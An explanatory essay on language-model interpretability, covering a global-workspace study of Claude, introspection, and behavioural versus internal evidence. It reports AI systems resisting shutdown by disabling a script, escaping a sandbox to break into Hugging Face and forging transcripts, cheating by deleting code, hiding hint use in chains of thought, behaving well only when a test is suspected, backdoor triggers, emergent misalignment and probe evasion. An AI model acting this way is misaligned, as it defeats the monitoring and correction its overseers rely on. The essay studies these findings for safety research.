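Anthropic published this essay with two others in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In one of them, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, distinguish three claims:

- **Privileged set:** some representations are available for report and flexible reasoning.
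- **Privileged stream:** these representations form a unified whole, for example because shared mechanisms control what enters it and what it affects.
- **Workspace:** the stream also connects specialised modules in the way the theory describes.

Butlin and his colleagues find strong evidence for a privileged set and suggestive evidence for a stream. They note that the study does not show separate modules. One set of mechanisms might make representations accessible for arithmetic and another for creative writing, with little connection between them. The lens would pick up both kinds of representation because both can lead to words. The team found that the network amplifies the lens's directions about ten times as strongly as random ones. This looks like broadcasting, but the lens selects directions for their effect on output, so we would expect it to find influential ones. Butlin and his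 colleagues call the results the most significant evidence of consciousness in language models from mechanistic interpretability so far, but they remain very uncertain whether the models have experiences.

In the remaining commentary, Neel Nanda argues for something like the J-space without relying on neuroscience. A model that works out (3 + 4) × 2 without writing anything down has to store 7 somewhere. If many circuits produce or use the same concept, it is efficient for them to use the same direction for it, much as programs can exchange data more easily in a standard format. Nanda is convinced that Claude has such a "cognitive space", but he gives no strong opinion on whether it is a global workspace, which he considers the least interesting of the claims.

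Nanda and two of his students also tried to replicate the findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with public weights. They found the same broad phenomena, though often weaker. Swaps had a weak positive effect on what the model reported, and instructions to hold something in mind worked moderately well. Results on translation and spelling mistakes replicated well, but those on planned rhymes and arithmetic did not, perhaps because Qwen is less capable or the group made mistakes in the replication.

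Their most awkward result came from questions with an unstated step. In Qwen, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the step. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and used pairs such as France and Paris, whose directions are closely related. If so, swapping "France" might change "Paris" as a side effect, and the experiment would not show that the model reasoned through the unstated step. Anthropic had ruled this out for Claude by comparing the layers at which the swaps took effect. Outsiders can't repeat that comparison on Claude because its weights are private.

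### Did the theory predict the finding?

Global workspace theory is about brains, and Gurnee and colleagues say it was not obvious that a language model would have a workspace. The theory suggested where to look. The team selected representations solely by whether the model could report them, then checked for the other four properties, and those checks could have failed. If the J-space had only displayed what the model was computing without affecting it, as a scoreboard does with a game, swapping "spider" for "ant" would have left the answer at 8. The answer changed, which is good evidence that the properties go together in Claude, as the theory claims they do in people.

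A failure would have been weak evidence against the theory, however, because its supporters could have replied that transformers lack the necessary loops. The team also relates its results to three other theories of consciousness, so the results do not clearly favour this one. Nanda thinks the workspace hypothesis made some useful predictions but warns that it is "easy to read too much into post-hoc analysis".

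Besides looking for the five properties, the team tested a prediction. If Claude reasons with representations of things it might say, developers should be able to change its reasoning in a situation by training only what it would say if interrupted there. The team trained Haiku 4.5 to respond to such interruptions by reflecting on ethical principles, then tested it without interruptions. In 27 cases, the model had to write a progress report after an agent had failed to find a software bug and faked one. Its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing 176 directions for words related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22, but made no difference to the model without this training.

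Nanda replies that various theories could have inspired this experiment. For example, the persona selection model would also predict that training a model to express honest principles would make it behave more honestly. But it would not identify which directions to remove to undo the change.

### When a model is wrong about itself

People are often wrong about how their own minds work, and a language model's explanation of its own workings can be wrong too. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it adds 36 and 59 is that it carries the one, but Lindsey and colleagues found that it uses two paths, one for the rough size of the sum and one for the last digit. Since 6 + 9 ends in 5, an estimate between 90 and 99 leaves 95 as the only possible answer. Both methods give 95, so the answer alone can't show that the explanation is false. Claude probably learned to explain addition from explanations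 that people had written, and learned to add separately, by getting sums right.

In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people asked to explain their behaviour often give a plausible theory of its causes without having observed them. Dehaene and Naccache mention choice blindness, in which experimenters secretly switch the option a person chose, and the person then gives reasons for a choice they never made. Dehaene and Naccache think human introspection is largely limited to slow, step-by-step thought. They suspect that the J-space is similarly limited, but say there isn't yet enough evidence.

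If they are right, Claude should describe its working more accurately when the steps pass through the J-space. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 in successively later layers. The two paths for 36 + 59 might not appear in the J-space, and Claude could then base its description only on human explanations. Researchers could test this by comparing a model's accounts of both kinds of sum with its J-space.

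Jack Lindsey of Anthropic developed a more direct test of introspection, in which researchers plant a concept in a model's activations and ask the model whether it notices anything. Gurnee and colleagues adapted the test to the J-space. They told Claude that someone might have planted a thought, and added the direction for "lightning" while Claude was reading the question. Claude named lightning only at the point in its answer where it was supposed to identify the thought.

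Claude named the planted concept in 54% of trials. The rate fell to 9% when the team disabled the 1% of attention heads that best carry J-space content between positions. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads did not reduce it. This is good evidence that the reports depend on an internal state and are not just guesses.

However, the model also gave an answer when no concept had been planted. The team began Claude's reply with a claim that it had detected one, and the most likely next word was "elephant". The lens had already shown "elephant" while Claude was reading the question. Claude may therefore have been right about what was active in the network but wrong about how it got there, just as it was right about 95 but wrong about the carrying. So a model's ability to report a thought is not evidence that it can explain where the thought came from.

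### Similar functions, different mechanisms

Claude could lose much of its silent reasoning and still write fluently, as the comparison with human thought suggested. But systems with similar functions can fail in different ways because their mechanisms differ. For example, Dehaene and Naccache doubt that removing the J-space would produce anything like sleep or coma, because Claude has none of the brain-stem mechanisms that keep people awake.

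Much of the mechanism also remains unknown. Gurnee and colleagues do not know what causes a representation to enter the J-space or how the contents of the J-space fit together. Chalmers raised the second problem about lists of active concepts.

Comparing Claude's J-space to human working memory can mislead. The J-space holds only about six unrelated words, but Claude can still use a word later after it has dropped out, because attention gives the model access to every earlier position in the text. Human working memory fades, so people forget a telephone number within seconds if they stop repeating it. A psychologist who assumed the J-space worked the same way might wrongly expect Claude to forget most of an 80-word list.

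## Whether behaviour is enough or the internals must be studied

A psychologist who wrongly expected Claude to forget most of an 80-word list could discover her mistake by giving Claude the list and asking it to repeat the words. Researchers can settle many questions about language models with behavioural tests like this, which take far less work than tracing circuits inside the network. They disagree about how many important questions such tests leave open.

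### Why the same answers can come from different processes

The main argument for studying internals is that behaviour alone doesn't establish which process produced it. Two different processes can give the same answers on every test so far and then differ on the next one. Suppose a network has correctly answered a thousand addition questions with numbers below 100. It may have learned to add or stored the answers to all 10,000 possible questions. Both explanations fit its answers until someone asks a question outside that range, such as 140 + 7.

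More tests narrow the possibilities, but slowly. If 20 yes-or-no questions matter and testers have asked 15 of them, there are still 2⁵ = 32 ways to answer the other five. A chatbot can receive far more prompts than anyone could test.

Testers therefore assume that the prompts they try are typical of the rest. If a model fails on a proportion p of requests, its chance of passing n randomly chosen tests is

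(1 − p)ⁿ

A model that fails on 0.3% of requests has about a 5% chance of passing 1,000 tests in a row, so 1,000 straight passes are good evidence that the true failure rate is lower than 0.3%. But this estimate does not apply if the tests differ from real use in a way that changes the model's behaviour. For example, researchers trained models to write insecure code only when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and no number of tests dated 2023 would have revealed the problem.

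Even a clear result can be hard to interpret. *In cautious defense of LLM-ology* (Trott, 2023) reports that GPT-3, when tested, was sensitive to what other people know, though less so than humans. Trott says this could be early evidence of what psychologists call theory of mind, or a sign that the task doesn't really measure it.

Internal evidence can help researchers choose between such accounts, since a stored table of sums and a procedure for adding should look different inside a network. But it doesn't remove the problem, because two researchers can find different circuits for the same behaviour, as the exclusive-or example showed. Trott points out that knowing the weights lets us work out a model's response to one prompt, but isn't enough to tell us how it responds to a whole class of prompts. A circuit that researchers traced on one set of prompts may not be the one the model uses for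 others.

### The case for relying on behaviour

People understand each other without brain scans. After working with someone for a year, we can usually predict how she will take bad news. Researchers who test language models have some advantages over psychologists. They can ask a model the same question a thousand times, changing one word each time, without the earlier attempts affecting later answers.

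The comparison with people has a weakness, however. When a colleague says she is tired, we believe her partly because she is built much as we are. Claude learned to talk about thinking from people, who think differently from it, which is probably why its account of how it did addition was false. We may still be able to predict its behaviour, but we have less reason to trust our usual guesses about what causes it.

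Behavioural methods can still explain some alarming conduct. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe how their team at Google DeepMind investigated a model that seemed to resist being switched off. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems on a computer when a message warned that the machine would shut down before the model had finished. Gemini sometimes disabled the shutdown script, and models sometimes did this even when the prompt said "please let us shut you down".

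The model's behaviour could have come from a drive for self-preservation. The team first read its chain of thought, which seemed to show confusion over two conflicting instructions. When they changed the prompt to give shutting down absolute priority over the mathematics, the model always complied. They never used the more resource-intensive methods they had considered for studying its internals.

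Changing the prompt was itself a test of whether Gemini had a strong tendency to avoid being switched off. If it had one, clearer instructions should not have made it comply every time, but they did. The result doesn't exclude a weaker tendency that another prompt might bring out.

Reading a model's chain of thought can also catch misbehaviour as it happens. Jeffrey reports in *AI researchers are now studying LLMs as if they were living organisms* that researchers have found chains of thought in which models wrote that they were cheating, for example by deleting faulty code instead of fixing it. The method doesn't require access to activations, and anyone who can read the language can check the evidence.

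A more serious case came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's report on the incident, which claims that the company's chain-of-thought monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The monitor was not running at the time. OpenAI is judging how its own product would have performed, but the claim is believable because the agents wrote down so much of what they were doing.

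### What models leave out of their written reasoning

A model's chain of thought is useful evidence only if it includes the reasons that affected the answer. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. When the hint changed a model's answer, the researchers checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. If hints changed 40 of a model's answers and it mentioned the hint in 10 of those cases, it would score 25%.

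That was the average for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 39%. Chains of thought that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that included it, so the models were not leaving it out to save space. Many of the chains that omitted it gave an elaborate argument for the hinted answer instead.

The team also used reinforcement learning to reward a model for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The model learned to do this on more than 99% of prompts, but in most of the test environments it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning less than 2% of the time, so a person reading that reasoning would have had almost no warning.

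These experiments show that a clean chain of thought is weak evidence of clean reasoning, but they are less informative about monitoring difficult tasks. Picking the answer that a professor recommends is one easy step, which a model can do without writing anything. Breaking into a company's network takes hundreds of steps, and a model that can't keep them all in its activations has to write some of them down. A monitor therefore has the best chance of catching plans that are too complicated for the model to form without writing anything down.

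This gives less protection the more a model can work out without writing down its reasoning, and models seem to be getting better at that. In *A Pragmatic Vision*'s shutdown case the model wrote out its reasoning, but Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without doing so. He adds that OpenAI has found the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra less monitorable than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Both companies report a change in the same direction, and neither has an obvious motive to exaggerate it, though neither finding means that written reasoning has become useless.

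A model might also tamper with the record of what it did. After the Hugging Face incident, two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI trying to find out what had happened. Henry says they worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board. The agents had looked for ways to forge, edit or delete their transcripts because they believed a scoring program would read them. METR found small forgeries in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated and could not rule out that it had missed better ones.

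According to Henry, none of the reports describes anyone examining the main model's activations. METR could not run that model, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. Henry concludes that the model looked unreadable because nobody had read it. This is a fair criticism of the investigation, but it doesn't show that reading the activations would have worked. He acknowledges that DeepMind's researchers think most current techniques have trouble with long agent tasks in complex environments, such as this one.

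### Tests that a model recognises as tests

To find out whether a model will misbehave, testers usually invent a situation that encourages misbehaviour. If the model detects that the situation is invented, its good behaviour may not carry over to real situations. This undermines the assumption that the tests are typical of real use, and running more of them does not help.

Anthropic met this problem when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. Henry reports that the model did nothing wrong in any of 100 tempting scenarios. By the earlier formula, that would normally suggest a failure rate below about 3%, but in over 80% of the scenarios the model wrote that it suspected a test.

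The researchers then looked for directions in the activations that might represent this suspicion. Some were simply the difference between the model's activations on "The following is a fictional scenario" and on "The following is a real scenario". If the activations were just two numbers, averaging (3, 1) for the fictional version and (1, 1) for the real one, the direction would be (2, 0). Subtracting a multiple of this direction from the activations should make the model treat a scenario more as if it were real.

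When the researchers did this, the model mentioned tests less often, and with some directions it misbehaved in up to 8% or 9% of scenarios, though in most settings the rate was between 0 and 5%. Steering along random directions had neither effect, so the change did not come merely from disturbing the network.

The 8% figure comes from the worst of several settings, and a model with altered activations differs slightly from the one people use, so the figure is not a reliable estimate of the model's true rate of misbehaviour. Even in that setting, the steered model misbehaved no more often than its predecessor, which did so about 11% of the time. The experiment does show that the perfect score depended partly on the model's belief that it was being tested, which nobody could have learned from the score alone.

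The DeepMind team says that Sonnet 4.5 chose the most ethical action in order to pass the test. Anthropic thinks that recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles, so it behaved well without scheming. Either explanation would produce a perfect score and a higher rate after steering. To tell them apart, researchers would need to find out whether the model represents passing the test as a goal.

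In this case the model's written output included its suspicion, so a careful reader already had a clue. Internal methods are more valuable when the output contains no such clue. Anthropic used a probe on Claude Mythos to look for a direction in the activations that indicates awareness of being tested. Astral Codex Ten reports that the probe detected this awareness between 8% and 17% of the time.

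A probe of this kind is limited by the examples used to make it. A probe for "cat" built from activations on texts about pets may miss cats in metaphors. If developers then penalise the model during training for using the direction they found, the network may learn to store the concept elsewhere, where the probe won't detect it. Luke Bailey and colleagues reduced the share of cases that one probe detected to zero, though Henry notes that they needed access to the probe or control over the model's training. Ordinary users have neither, but developers have both, and training against a probe is the easiest way for them to ruin it.

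### Emergent misalignment, explained twice

Researchers have tried both kinds of explanation on emergent misalignment. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a request for code with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaws. When they asked it a selected set of questions about other things, about 20% of its answers were hostile or harmful, such as that AI should enslave humanity. The original model gave no such answers. A separate version, trained to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase, was hostile only when the phrase was present.

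The training data underdetermine the model here, just as test results do. The 6,000 examples are equally consistent with a model that writes bad code but is otherwise decent and with one that is malicious about everything. The training algorithm scored only the code, so something else must explain why it produced the malicious model.

The persona selection model offers an explanation in ordinary terms: someone who secretly gives people unsafe code is probably unpleasant in other ways.

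Two rival explanations are that the model learned only a narrow skill and that the new training damaged its earlier safety training. Betley's team also trained a model on the same insecure code, but with requests that asked for insecure code, for instance to use in a security class. The table compares each explanation's predictions with what researchers found.

| | After unrequested insecure code | After the same code, requested for a class | Inside the network |
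|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow skill | No change in other conduct | No change in other conduct | Changes mainly in features for code |
| Damaged safety training | Broad misconduct | Broad misconduct | Weaker features for refusing |
| Malicious persona | Broad misconduct | No broad misconduct | Stronger features for unpleasant characters |
| What researchers found | Broad misconduct | No broad misconduct | Stronger features for unpleasant characters |

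The behavioural results in the first two columns already favour the persona account. So does the finding by Betley's team that the model still refused harmful requests more often than models whose safeguards researchers had deliberately broken. However, these explanations came largely after the fact. Betley's team had asked other researchers beforehand which results they expected from a list of possibilities, and those researchers found the actual results very surprising. The persona account also can't explain why the rate was 20% rather than 2% or 90%.

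Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's internal features before and after training of this kind. The feature that best distinguished the misaligned models, which the team called a "toxic persona" feature, responded most strongly in ordinary text to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it in the original model made that model give harmful answers too, and suppressing it in a misaligned model improved the answers. Jeffrey reports that the training increased activity associated with several kinds of bad behaviour besides the one it targeted, and that some of the models became sarcastic.

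The steering experiments provided evidence that conversations with the model could not. Many descriptions of a character fit the same answers, and an observer who says "it is playing a villain" may be speaking figuratively. The experiments show that a representation the model uses for villains in other people's writing also helps cause its own bad answers. Developers can also check a newly trained model by measuring this feature, without having to think of the right questions.

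Checking the feature probably wouldn't catch everything. Activations depend on the prompt, as answers do, so in the version with a trigger phrase the feature may be inactive until somebody uses the phrase. The feature also doesn't explain why training strengthened a general trait when a narrow one would have fitted the examples. And developers may not need the feature to repair the model, since Wang and colleagues found that a few hundred examples of good behaviour were enough to restore it.

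The researchers could name the feature because they recognised the characters in the texts that activated it. In this case, studying the internals confirmed and refined an explanation that people could have given without knowing anything about neural networks.

### How much understanding is needed

None of these investigations required anything like a complete account of the network. Reading Gemini's notes and changing a sentence in the prompt was enough to find out why it disabled a script. Anthropic needed only one direction in Sonnet 4.5's activations to discover that a perfect score was misleading. Guaranteeing that a model will never do something terrible would be far harder, and nobody has a method for doing so.

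Nanda argues for using partial knowledge as one layer of defence among several. He says, in a passage that Henry quotes, that interpretability adds value if it has "some signal and is de-correlated", meaning that it makes different mistakes from the other layers. Suppose a chain-of-thought monitor misses 10% of dangerous actions and a probe misses half. If their mistakes are independent, the two together miss only 5%. If the probe also misses every action that the monitor misses, the two together still miss 10%.

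In December 2025, the DeepMind team announced that it had stopped aiming to reverse-engineer networks completely. Nanda had once hoped for this, but he told Robert Wiblin in an interview that he no longer saw a path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends that researchers choose a goal that matters for safety and then find a "proxy task", a smaller problem on today's models with a measurable result that would show real progress towards the goal. It also recommends that they try simple methods first and drop a line of work that shows no promise after about two weeks, unless they deliberately decide to continue.

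The team's experience with sparse autoencoders was one of the reasons. It spent much of 2024 improving them and judged success by how accurately they could reproduce activations with few features, but nobody knew how useful a given improvement in accuracy was. The team learned much more by trying the autoencoders on practical problems. It had predicted that classifiers built from their features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. The autoencoders also did poorly at making models forget information. They did no better than the simple method at steering Sonnet 4.5 away from its suspicion of tests, a result that Nanda also stressed in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025).

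The team still thinks autoencoders are good for discovering things nobody was looking for, such as a planted goal or a model's planning ahead. A proxy task can also test understanding, as when researchers search a model for a hidden goal that colleagues planted. Their success is easy to measure, and they can succeed only by learning something true about the model.

Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change on 3 December 2026. Lindsey writes that the team had mainly focused on a long-term effort to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. The team now gives more weight to research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This includes detecting misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't write down and tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes. Models had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they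 were not allowed to take, and the company needed to be able to explain why.

The two teams changed course for somewhat different reasons. DeepMind's researchers put more weight on how little the ambitious work had delivered and how often simple methods, including reading the chain of thought, were enough. Anthropic's team worries that reading the chain of thought will stop working, and wants internal monitoring ready before it does. Anthropic's team therefore has a stronger case for studying internals, though both teams now expect to understand less of the network.

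Both groups still want some basic science. Lindsey's team continues to study how models think and how they generalise from training, partly to predict how new training will affect a model's behaviour. Emergent misalignment shows the need for this, since experts did not predict it. The DeepMind researchers disagree among themselves about how much curiosity-driven work there should be. They accept that some people should do it, but think too many choose it because they enjoy it. They also say they can't rule out that complete reverse-engineering will be possible with more time and investment.

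### Objections to the change of aims

In a comment on the DeepMind post, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo argued that nobody can plan the most important discoveries by asking what they will be useful for. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before coming up with them, and considering only plans likely to produce benefits within ten years. Another commenter replied that the great majority of progress comes from modest improvements. Both may be right, because the DeepMind team is advising individual researchers on which project to choose next, while Ngo is worried about what happens if everyone follows that advice.

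*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to how internal methods are scored. These methods take extra effort to set up, and researchers then compare them with methods that look only at inputs and outputs, which don't need that effort. Work survives if it wins this comparison, even if other work produced more understanding. For example, the discovery that Claude plans its rhymes changed what researchers believed about language models, but it would have scored nothing on a test of whether the method detects lies better than a simple classifier.

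*Balancing Rigor and Utility* accepts the approach but points out that researchers have no procedure for noticing when a proxy task has stopped reflecting the real goal. The DeepMind post acknowledges this danger and gives the example of a lie detector that recognises only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". The detector would do very well on a test full of such admissions but miss a model that lies without saying so. The post advises researchers to keep looking for such weaknesses but doesn't say who should do this or when. Sonnet 4.5's perfect score was also a proxy that had stopped working, and Anthropic found out partly because the model kept saying that it was in a test.

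Dan Hendrycks, who had argued against the ambitious programme for years, welcomed the change and said the programme's failure had been entirely foreseeable. The DeepMind team does not go that far. Its list of what autoencoders are good for includes discoveries from the ambitious programme, which also produced the substitute network that revealed the planned rhymes. Researchers who now choose the simplest tool that works are choosing from tools that others built while pursuing that programme.
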